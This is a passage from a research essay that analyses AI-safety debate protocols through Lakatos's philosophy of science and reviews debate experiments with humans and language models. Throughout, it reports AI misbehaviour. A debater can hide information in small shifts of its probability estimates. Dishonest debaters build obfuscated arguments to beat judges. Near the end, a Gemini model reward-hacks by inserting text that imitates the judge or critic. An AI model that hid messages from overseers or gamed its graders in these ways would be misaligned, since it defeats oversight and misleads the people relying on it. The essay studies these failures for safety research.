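Stability, the condition that small errors in sub-claims do not change the verdict on the main claim, probably fails in its strictest form. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a vague question before presenting any evidence, and a wrong interpretation can invalidate everything that follows.

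Even if all seven assumptions hold, the theorems guarantee only the verdict. Holland and colleagues study a protocol in which one debater estimates probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. They show that this debater can shift its estimates slightly in one direction and still win, using the pattern of shifts to pass on information about something else. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A developer who also cares about what debaters communicate to people needs a separate argument for that.

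### An illustration with numbers

Measured values can replace some of the ideal values in the theorems. For example, suppose Alice defends a false claim by dividing it into parts, and Bob has to follow her error down through d levels. If he picks the faulty branch at each level with probability p, independently of his other choices, he reaches the error with probability p^d.

| Chance of picking the faulty branch (p) | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
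|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

The PSPACE theorem assumes that p, the probability of picking the right branch, is 1. An experimenter could plant errors in arguments, measure how often a real model picks the right branch, and use that frequency as p instead.

If each claim has two branches, p = 0.5 means that Bob is guessing. In general, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a debater who picks at random among q sub-claims at each of d levels catches the lie with probability 1/q^d. With two branches and ten levels, Bob would catch the lie in about one of every 1,000 training debates.

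Alice would still do better by being honest. With a perfect judge, she always wins when her claim is true. When it is false, she wins 65% of the time if p is 0.9 and 99.9% of the time if p is 0.5, so in the second case honesty raises her chance of winning by only 0.1 percentage points. If judges wrongly rejected true statements slightly more often in honest arguments than in dishonest ones, she would win more often by lying.

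A single measurement of p can also mislead. Suppose Bob knows exactly where the error is in 80% of debates and guesses between two branches at each level in the rest. He chooses correctly 90% of the time at the first level. If his choices were independent, he would have a 35% chance of reaching the error after ten levels, but they aren't, and he reaches it about 80% of the time. Experimenters therefore have to test whole debates as well as single choices.

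### Conditions that are hard to check

Some of the published conditions are so strict that nobody could confirm them by sampling. One theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* guarantees that more than 95% of a trained system's answers are right. It requires, among other things, that the system can answer every sub-question correctly and that the arguments are stable. Each of these conditions may fail on at most a fraction 0.01/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where ρ measures how much an argument can magnify errors in its sub-claims. In the earlier example of a majority vote among papers, with two thirds in favor, ρ is 4.

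With ρ = 4 and five levels, each condition may fail on only about one question in 400,000. To be 95% confident of a failure rate that low, an experimenter would need to test more than a million questions and see no failures. Training may well succeed under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A result like p^d is easier to use because it shows how performance declines as a condition gets further from the ideal.

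### Which assumption failed?

In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To predict what an instrument will show, they need the hypothesis, a theory of the instrument, and assumptions about the conditions of the experiment. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of these is wrong, but not which one.

Debate experiments have the same problem. If liars keep winning, a researcher can blame tired judges, weak debaters, too little training or an unstable argument. With seven assumptions, there are many ways to explain away a failure, and any of them might be correct.

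Lakatos agreed that logic does not determine what to blame. But he required a repair to predict something new, so a researcher who blames the judges has to say what else would happen if the judges were the problem.

The formula p^d shows how this could work. Suppose the honest debater exposes 81% of false arguments in two-level debates. One researcher blames the debaters, who pick the faulty branch only 90% of the time at each level. Another thinks the debaters always find the error but the judges misjudge 19% of final claims. A longer debate can separate these explanations. At ten levels, the success rate should fall to 35% if the debaters are to blame and their choices are independent, but stay at 81% if the judges are to blame and the final claims are no harder to judge. If the rate stays at 81% and the first researcher replies only that long debates are somehow different, the reply is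 what Lakatos called ad hoc₁, because it predicts nothing new.

Researchers could also protect debate from counterevidence by restricting the claim to cases where the conditions hold. "Debate works on stable questions" is empty if the only sign that a question was stable is that debate worked on it. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the condition separately from the outcome, preferably before the debate.

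Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose a check of this kind in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for debates in which one model gives an answer and another criticizes it. Before using debate, a developer would test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. They drew these conditions from five pairings of models, three of which benefited from debate, so they call their rule a hypothesis to be tested on new pairings.

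### What the theorems contribute

The theorems may have led people to predictions they would not otherwise have thought of, even if a sceptic is right that all the empirical content lies in the assumptions.

Many of these assumptions can be identified without a theorem. Anyone organizing a debating contest would worry about biased judges and unequal teams. Human experiments showed that debaters could be unable to find a flaw they knew was there. Elasky and colleagues learned from transcripts that judges may fail to check a critic's claims. The theorems omit this problem because their judge always runs its check. The p^d formula can be derived from just the rules of the game and some arithmetic.

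Other predictions come more directly from the proofs. Theorists defined stability precisely while looking for rules under which a debater with limited computing power could still win. The same work produced a way for developers to use a debater's payoff to estimate how often its answers are right, which they cannot observe directly. In that protocol, a debater who gives correct answers and stable arguments can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the opponent does. If the debater is wrong on some share of questions, a suitable opponent can lower the payoff by nearly the same share. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable opponent exists. Against a badly trained opponent, a debater could earn a high payoff with wrong answers, so the estimate still depends on whether training has produced good play.

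Another limitation of the theorems is that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Honest debaters may usually win even if judges make mistakes, just as a bridge may stand even if its steel is weaker than the label claims. Most of the results in the last column of the table of assumptions would therefore remove the guarantee without showing that debate fails.

Li and colleagues come closest to a necessary condition. They prove that if a protocol uses human judgment only as an oracle, the number of questions needed to find a false sub-claim grows at least in proportion to ρ^d, where ρ is the sensitivity of the best available way to break down the claim. Fragile arguments therefore take many questions to check under any such protocol. If an experiment found that real debaters could check them reliably with few questions, we could conclude from the theorem that the debaters were exploiting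 some pattern in people's judgments that the oracle model leaves out.

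## Did the later protocols add content or only protect the idea?

Theorists have revised the debate protocol several times since 2018, often because somebody found a way for the dishonest debater to win. Lakatos expected researchers to protect a programme's central idea in this way, and asked only that each revision predict something new. A theorem alone predicts nothing, so the fair test is to combine each revision with what its designers assumed or hoped about real debaters, and ask what the combination rules out.

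### Cross-examination and the hope it raised

Cross-examination was one of a series of rules that Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI added when their test debates went wrong. They first found that liars dodged questions, so they made the debaters state explicit claims and argue about one at a time. Liars then exploited vague wording, so the researchers let each debater question isolated copies of the other.

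*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists several more of these rules. Some liars made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers let debaters argue about which answer the claims supported. Others kept steering the debate back to the same question, so the researchers deducted points for choosing the next topic. A liar could also overstate a probability. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%, the liar's figure will look better than the honest one 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead of counting wins.

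Each rule blocks one trick and implies nothing about other tricks or other kinds of question, so the rules are ad hoc₁ by Lakatos's strict standard.

Cross-examination raised a larger hope because it came with the NEXP theorem. Barnes and Christiano recall that the theorem suggested debate could reward the right answer whenever there is an argument for it whose every step a person can follow, even if the argument is exponentially long. They never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they hoped that a capable model could think about such arguments compactly and spell out only the parts a judge needed to see.

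This hope predicts something new. Once cross-examination has forced the liar to commit to one meaning, the honest debater should win, even on questions whose full argument nobody could read. The prediction covers much more than ambiguous words, so the revision is not ad hoc₁ if we count the hope as part of it. But the prediction failed in the same team's debates, and Barnes and Christiano called the hope "overly optimistic". On this reading, cross-examination is ad hoc₂. The rule may still be useful, and Barnes and colleagues thought it seemed to help in practice.

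### A flaw that neither debater can find

Dishonest debaters defeated this hope with obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the computation available, even if both know the conclusion is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method finds the two primes in a practical amount of time. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, and supports this with the test and a proof that the test works. The liar says that it has none, and defends this by picking some number X and making two separate claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one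 could also factor RSA-2048.

Suppose the two debaters continue the halving game, arguing over which half of the range contains the smaller factor. That factor is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so they need about 1,024 halvings to reach a single number. An honest debater who guesses every time reaches the factor with probability 1/2¹⁰²⁴, no better than guessing it at the start.

The liar can make the same complaint about the honest argument, that one of its steps must be wrong but it is hard to say which. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will find no errors in the honest one and almost certainly none in the liar's.

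Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate, since a judge could probably see that the liar's argument depends on an enormous search and the honest one does not. They were more worried about ordinary language, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Their recipe starts with a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar asserts this sub-claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process many times. Some of the sub-claims will be false, but the liar doesn't need to know which.

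They concluded that if the debaters are limited to P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is a close relative of NP in which one side writes a polynomial-length proof, and a polynomial-time checker that can toss coins accepts good proofs and rejects bad claims with high probability. Apart from the coin tosses, this is what a judge can do with a single statement from Alice and no opponent. The additional problems that a judge can decide through many turns of debate, and the further ones added by cross-examination, therefore require debaters who can find any flaw.

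The limit exists because, if nobody knows where the flaw is, the honest debater can do no better than check steps at random. That works when the argument is short, or when it could only be wrong if it contained many flaws. But someone with enough computing power to check that many steps doesn't need a debate. As Barnes and Christiano point out, both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a person could check every step.

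They expected this to matter in practice because people, and probably models, know many things for reasons they cannot fully explain. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step.

The discovery of the problem added content, although Lakatos's labels for repairs do not apply to it because it was not a repair. The earlier hope implied that honest debaters should win disputes over long arguments. Since 2020, we should expect them to do badly when the argument is long, a single error can overturn it, and neither debater knows where the error is. An experimenter could test this by constructing such arguments. Barnes and Christiano reached this insight mainly by watching people debate. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy might be too hard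 to compute, but the debates newly showed how easily people could create that situation.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater does a feasible amount of work and the judge does far less. It prevents obfuscation with the three-move protocol described earlier. Alice writes out her entire argument before Bob names a faulty step, so he never has to guess which half of an unwritten argument contains the flaw.

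The guarantee is stronger than the 2018 one in that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

The 2023 protocols also handle chance, which the 2018 paper had no general way to do. People disagree, so a question put to a random person has a probability of "yes" rather than a fixed answer. Alice states that probability at each step, and the debaters then generate a random number that decides the outcome. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, which is random as long as one of the copies chose at random, so a liar can't choose a series of favorable outcomes. Bob can stop at any step and dispute Alice's probability.

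Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would agree it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people whether it does, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up. In a computation with 1,000 steps, an error of a tenth of a percentage point at each step could, in the worst case, reverse the result. The theorem therefore requires that if every human probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows as K², and K may be as large as the number of steps. For a computation with a million steps, the protocol saves work only if K is well below 1,000. The theorem guarantees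 only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise that to about 98%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to narrow the range of questions to achieve this. Alice's complete argument must be short enough to write down, and a person with enough time must be able to check every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies this to a programmer, who would have to explain every piece of the code so fully that the explanation already answered any plausible criticism. The theorem covers NP and MA with human judgment added as an oracle, so it stays within the limit Barnes and Christiano had found. It also assumes that the honest debater can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

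Doubly-efficient debate is not ad hoc₁ because, unlike earlier versions, it predicts that a critic much weaker than the liar should still win if the whole argument is written out. Earlier theorists had assumed evenly matched debaters, so they had no reason to expect this. The prediction would fail if weaker critics read every line of a stronger model's argument and still missed the bad steps. The protocol is also not ad hoc₃, since Irving and colleagues had listed unlimited computing power and chance among the simplifications to remove. But it leaves out most of what made debate attractive, which was that a short debate could stand in for an argument too long to write.

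### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tried to recover some of those longer arguments. One debater, Alice the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, Bob the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and does not have to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more Bob's estimate agrees with her.
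2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the claim that Alice has just divided. If they imply a different figure from the one Bob gave before, and Alice named the right direction, she gains in proportion to the gap. If she named the wrong direction, she loses by the same amount.
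5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict and whether she named the right direction.

Under these rules, obfuscation gains Alice very little. Suppose she divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to choose one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. She will probably choose a true one, where Bob is off by 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he is off by about one percentage point. Bob lost the older game if he could not find the flaw, but here Alice gains almost nothing unless she can find a mistake in his probabilities.

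An honest Alice can still win. Suppose her claim is true but Bob gives it a 10% chance. If he then gives sensible probabilities for the sub-claims, they imply a much higher probability for the main claim, and Alice gains from the difference. If he keeps his probabilities consistent with the 10%, he must be badly wrong about at least one sub-claim. Alice pursues that error through further sub-claims until Bob contradicts himself or a person contradicts him. The stakes rise quickly enough that her gain at that point exceeds all her earlier losses.

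This works only if Bob cannot hide a large error by spreading it across many sub-claims. Suppose a true claim depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. He is off by only 10 percentage points on each sub-claim, but his probabilities imply that the main claim is certainly false. The theorem therefore requires stability, which means that if every sub-claim's probability is off by at most ε, the chance of getting the main claim wrong is at most ρε. In this example ρ is 10. If the claim instead rests on the majority of three witnesses who all agree, ρ is 1.5, so an error of 10 points on each witness can cause an error of at most 15 points on the claim.

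The theorem shows that Bob can find good enough probabilities to defeat a lying Alice, using a strategy that takes only moderately more computation than hers when q, the number of sub-claims she offers at a time, is small. The proof builds this strategy by repeatedly looking for a test by which Alice could tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, and adjusting the probabilities until no such test works. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The guarantee is therefore useful only for arguments that branch into a few parts at a time.

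This guarantee is also weaker than the 2023 one in two ways. First, the payoffs favor correct answers only on average over a set of questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. Second, it describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (Alice) commits to a strategy and the other (Bob) then chooses the best reply. Because Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

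In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained where stable arguments might come from. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim, a debater can combine them by majority vote so that a few errors do not matter. They left open how often real questions offer such evidence. UK AISI considers this a separate problem, because an AI system might supply a dozen pieces of evidence that all go back to one source, and a judge who thought they were independent would become overconfident.

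Beth Barnes, who had led the work on obfuscated arguments, replied in the comments that she was impressed by the proof but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. The original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. A judge can always avoid being fooled by refusing to trust either. Prover-estimator debate treats fragile arguments similarly, because Alice loses on average when she uses one, even if her conclusion is true. Barnes added that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original account.

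She wanted a protocol that could distinguish the cases where debaters would know where a flaw was if one existed. A mathematician, for instance, may be able to tell quickly whether a lemma in the proof of a primality test is right, but not which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Prover-estimator debate does not use this difference. It also requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving expected that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not counter.

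Barnes's objection resembles the charge of being ad hoc₁, that the theorists excluded the cases that caused trouble and learned nothing else. She is right that they excluded those cases, but the new protocol has other implications. Critics who can only say how unsure they are should be enough to remove the advantage of obfuscation. Whether a debate succeeds should depend more on how fragile the argument is than on how many parts it has. Training should go better when Bob gets several updates for each of Alice's. The earlier protocols could not have yielded this last prediction, because it comes from the type of equilibrium in the new protocol's proof. If predictions like these fail, the protocol will turn out to be ad hoc₂.

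### Counting what the judge reads

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified how much of a debate a judge has to read, which the earlier theorems had left vague. This added content to the idea rather than protecting it, since nobody had found a new dishonest strategy to guard against.

The judge needs to read at most 43 bits for a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, and each doubling of the circuit adds one bit. Letting the judge toss coins hardly helps. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For a question of a million bits, that is about 17, compared with 20 for a judge who must always be right.

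The paper's return to debaters with unlimited computing power is less of a step backwards from 2023 than it seems, because in this protocol Alice only has to run the circuit and Bob only has to check her work. A computer that handled a billion gates a second would get through 2⁴⁰ of them in under 20 minutes. A more serious limitation is that every gate performs a simple logical operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the count when some steps need human judgment.

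If real critics find the faulty step, the result predicts that the judge's reading will grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. The theorists themselves listed as an open problem whether debates between language models show this scaling. A failure would also be informative, because the judge's task barely changes between a small circuit and a huge one. If verdicts got worse as circuits grew, we would suspect that Bob was missing errors. The result is therefore theoretically progressive if we grant the assumption about critics, although it concerns tasks that a computer could check without debate.

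### Random checks and fragile arguments

The latest revision began when Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error in the 2025 theorem. The corrected definition of stability matched fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already knew. They then worked with Brown-Cohen to design a simpler protocol based on it, which they published in 2026.

Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how well someone can hide the errors that would overturn a conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and the weights in any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

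In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, most of a field's papers have to support Alice's claim. If there are 99 papers, a majority is 50. If Alice says that 66 support her but her claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she has misreported at least 17. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If she says that only 50 support her, one error is enough to overturn the claim, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1.

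| Alice's argument about 99 papers | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a false sub-claim | Debates needed over three levels (roughly ρ³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and 66 are said to support her | 17 | About 4 | At least 26% | 64 |
| A majority is enough, and 50 are said to support her | 1 | 50 | At least 2% | 125,000 |
| All 99 have to support her, and all are said to | 1 | 99 | At least 1% | 970,299 |

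The last column covers a case where each paper's correctness depends on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, which puts 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of ending on a false one. About 190 debates would catch a lie with 95% probability, with people judging only one bottom-level claim in each.

In the second case, Bob does not have to search, because he wins immediately if ρ exceeds a preset limit. This limits the work required, but Alice also loses when she truthfully reports that exactly 50 papers support her.

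The new protocol removes several weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Bob no longer has to assign a probability to every combination of sub-claims. For a majority vote, for example, he can calculate his weights with one division. He also doesn't have to know as much as Alice, only to understand how her conclusion depends on its parts. We should expect weak critics to catch strong liars even when nobody has written out the whole argument, as long as the argument is robust. That goes beyond the 2023 protocol, which required the whole argument, and the 2025 protocol, which required a critic with comparable knowledge.

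Debate still can't feasibly settle the RSA-2048 case, because the liar's argument divides into two claims that must both be true. This makes ρ equal to 2 at each level, so 1,024 levels again require 2¹⁰²⁴ debates. For mathematical claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could instead be required to supply proofs that a computer can check, leaving debate for less formal evidence.

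Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of questions applies to any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, which the debaters and the judge can question but not inspect. Their proof makes the checker's task easier by assuming that Bob is honest, treating him and the judge as a single checker, and showing this checker the complete tree of claims. Any checker will ask about some claims at the bottom more often than others. If ρ is large at every level, there must be some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion but that the checker rarely asks about. The checker can't distinguish a false argument with those errors from a true one until it happens to ask about one of them.

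For example, a checker that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of levels. For three levels, the minimum is 52 questions if ρ is 4 and about 776,000 if ρ is 99.

These questions include those Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. A judge can use doubly-efficient debate on the whole tree and ask people only one question, but Bob would then have to examine all 970,299 claims himself. The lower bound therefore applies to the total work of checking, and using people's time more efficiently cannot bring that total below it.

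The black-box assumption lets the proof move errors around freely, because one answer from a black box implies nothing about any other. Real judgments follow patterns. For example, someone who rejects one study because it had no control group will probably reject the next study that lacks one. A protocol that used such patterns could escape the bound, which is why Li and colleagues say that theory has to relax the assumption to make further progress.

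*How to Avoid Debate* shows that if the oracle's answers follow a suitably simple algebraic formula, and a cheating prover has limited computing power, the judge needs only one question to the oracle and no second debater. Human judgment probably follows no such formula. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could completely open the black box of human judgment, since that would be like reading the program that produces a person's judgments. They suggest looking for weaker assumptions, or for ways that Bob could exploit the limits on what Alice can compute.

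This revision rules out more than any other. It implies that weak critics should do well on robust arguments, and that no critic limited to a few questions should do well on fragile ones unless human judgment has a pattern to exploit. Either prediction could be false of real models, so the revision is not ad hoc₁. It is also hard to call ad hoc₃, because it came from studying the condition that the previous theorem needed.

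### Smaller classes or better conditions?

On one reading, this history is a retreat. The theorists began with PSPACE and went up to NEXP. Barnes and Christiano then lowered the limit to MA for debaters that could exist. The 2023 protocol required complete written arguments, and the next ones required stable arguments. At each stage, the theorists gave up the questions that had caused trouble. The guarantees still don't cover long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, or much of what experts know from experience. UK AISI describes every protocol up to 2025 as insufficient in at least some way.

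Some of the remaining problems also concern the protocols more than the supervision of AI. UK AISI asks whether theorists can remove one of the factors in the bound on Bob's computation. Lakatos complained about this sort of question in Carnap's programme. But UK AISI also asks how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, which matters to anyone who has to rely on an AI system's research.

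The later protocols can also be read as adding content, if content is judged by what the theorems exclude. The 2018 and 2019 theorems reached large complexity classes by letting the debaters compute anything. Real models are nowhere near that powerful, so a failed debate between them counted for little against those theorems. Each later condition reduced the number of questions covered but made a failure on the remaining ones harder to explain away. Lakatos would count that as a gain in content, which the size of a complexity class does not measure.

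The newest condition is also easier to check than the previous one. In prover-estimator debate, stability depends on the true answers to the sub-claims, which nobody knows during a debate about a hard question. In the 2026 protocol, Bob calculates ρ from the answers that Alice claims. An experimenter could do the same before the debate starts, sort arguments into robust and fragile ones, and then see which debates go well.

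The second reading fits the protocols from 2023 onwards better, but there are two reasons for caution. First, ρ has a definite value only if everyone agrees how the sub-claims combine. "Most of the papers" is a clear rule, but a lawyer's case or an engineer's judgment that a design is safe rarely comes with one. If the debaters first have to argue about the rule, that argument may itself be fragile.

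The second is that success on robust arguments may not show that debate was responsible. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate* is a special case of theirs, and under that condition a single prover is enough. The two results overlap only partly, because the single-prover method needs a fixed description of the whole computation at the start, while debaters can divide up a claim as they go along. Where they do overlap, both theories predict that a weak judge will reach the right answer. An experiment on robust arguments would therefore favor debate over the single-prover method only if it also included questions whose computation nobody could describe in advance.

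## What experiments with people and language models have tested

Researchers have run debate experiments since 2018, first with image classifiers, then with people and language models. Most of these experiments used a looser game than any theorem does. In this game, a judge reads an answer and some arguments about it, then gives a verdict. Only one published experiment appears to have trained language models on a protocol taken from a theorem, and its debaters learned almost nothing.

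### Digits, physics puzzles and hidden stories

The debaters in the 2018 digit game played almost optimally, which is hard to arrange with language models. Irving and colleagues used a search program for both sides. Before choosing a pixel, the program tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would rule on each. The honest side won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, far more often than the judge was right when shown random pixels.

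The game therefore tested whether the honest player wins before an unreliable judge when both sides play well, and the honest player usually did. Most of the successful lies involved eights and nines, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that these lies worked because players could reveal only inked pixels, so nobody could rule out an 8 by pointing to a blank spot. The players needed no training and could not misreport a pixel, so the game did not test whether training produces good play or whether judges can follow arguments in words.

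The OpenAI debates of 2019 and 2020 had people in every role. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not, and one of them defended a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues started by showing short debates to paid online workers and comparing the workers' verdicts with their earlier opinions. They moved away from this, partly because the workers rushed, and instead set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They wanted the honest debater's advantage to be obvious without statistics. Their early debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

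Obfuscated arguments violated the assumption that the honest debater can find the flaw. Other problems concerned the judge. In the proofs, a debate ends on a claim so small that the judge can hardly get it wrong. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments as trees of sub-claims, each tree in one pair had about 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. At the bottom of these trees, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, 100% against 96%. The claims were small enough, but judging them took more precision than people have, because the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

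In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly tested debate on reading comprehension. They showed the debaters a long text and hid it from the judge, so a gap in information stood in for a gap in ability. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that in 46% of mistakes, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael went on to train the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In these studies, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, so the experiments tested whether a judge can pick the right side. They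 could not show whether debate training leads a model to choose right answers itself, which was the purpose of the 2018 proposal.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in which a prover divides a claim into parts and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. The questions were about passages that were often several thousand words long. Separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator. When a debate reached a claim that counted as simple, larger commercial models settled it by majority vote, in place of a human judge.

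Training lasted up to 100 rounds. After every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. They adjusted the prover only once every five rounds, in line with the theory that the estimator should be updated several times for each update to the prover.

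Neither debater learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score varied widely between rounds. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days to complete 120 rounds. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

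Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale". They argue that ordinary training may not find honest play even if it is an equilibrium of the game. That may well be true, and Lechner and colleagues have proved that it happens in some specially constructed cases, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Guan and Hou tracked how far the trained prover had moved from the original model, and the distance hardly changed. If the incentives had caused the failures, we would expect the prover to learn something, such as how to benefit from false claims. In their abstract, Guan and Hou describe debaters that settle into exploiting the estimator, but in their results the prover behaves much like one that was never trained.

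The limitations Guan and Hou list suggest simpler explanations. They used small models. To save computing, they also kept the debates shallow and used few sub-claims, which ruled out the long, lopsided arguments where obfuscation arises. They did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, although the protocol was designed to deal with it. The training did not directly reward sensible sub-claims, and nonsensical ones probably made the verdicts noisier, which gave the estimator less to learn from.

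Guan and Hou describe two other systems, a single model that answers alone and a debate without probabilities, but report results only for prover-estimator debate with and without training. It would have helped to train a single small model in the same way for comparison. If that model also failed to learn, the problem would lie in the training and not in debate.

The experiment also departed from the theorem by rewarding the estimator for accuracy instead of for beating the prover, and by having it judge sub-claims one by one, whereas the theorem requires a probability for every combination. More importantly, the theorem applies only to stable arguments, and sub-claims that drift away from the main claim do not form an argument at all. Guan and Hou accept that their results do not refute the protocol. The results do not count against the 2018 theorem either. Guan and Hou describe that theorem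 as a result about polynomial-time debaters, but Irving and colleagues allowed the debaters unlimited computing power.

So the experiment is evidence against the assumption that training leads to good play, but only for small models and this training method. Other assumptions failed before obfuscation could become a problem.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

Google DeepMind had much more success with larger models and a simpler game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model trains on grades given by another. The trained model often learns to get high grades without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

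Their version of Alice solves a competition math problem, and Bob reads her solution and criticizes it. A weaker model, which does not change during training, then judges whether her final answer is correct. They asked the judge eight times. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favor and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. A single Gemini model played both parts and learned from both. The debate training did not use the problems' known answers, which the researchers kept to measure how well it was working.

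| What the model trained on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on Alice's solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points, or about 45%, between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think the results after peak accuracy matter more. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while the judge's grades kept rising. Alice had learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. On a task with no known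 answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than the small difference in peak accuracy suggests.

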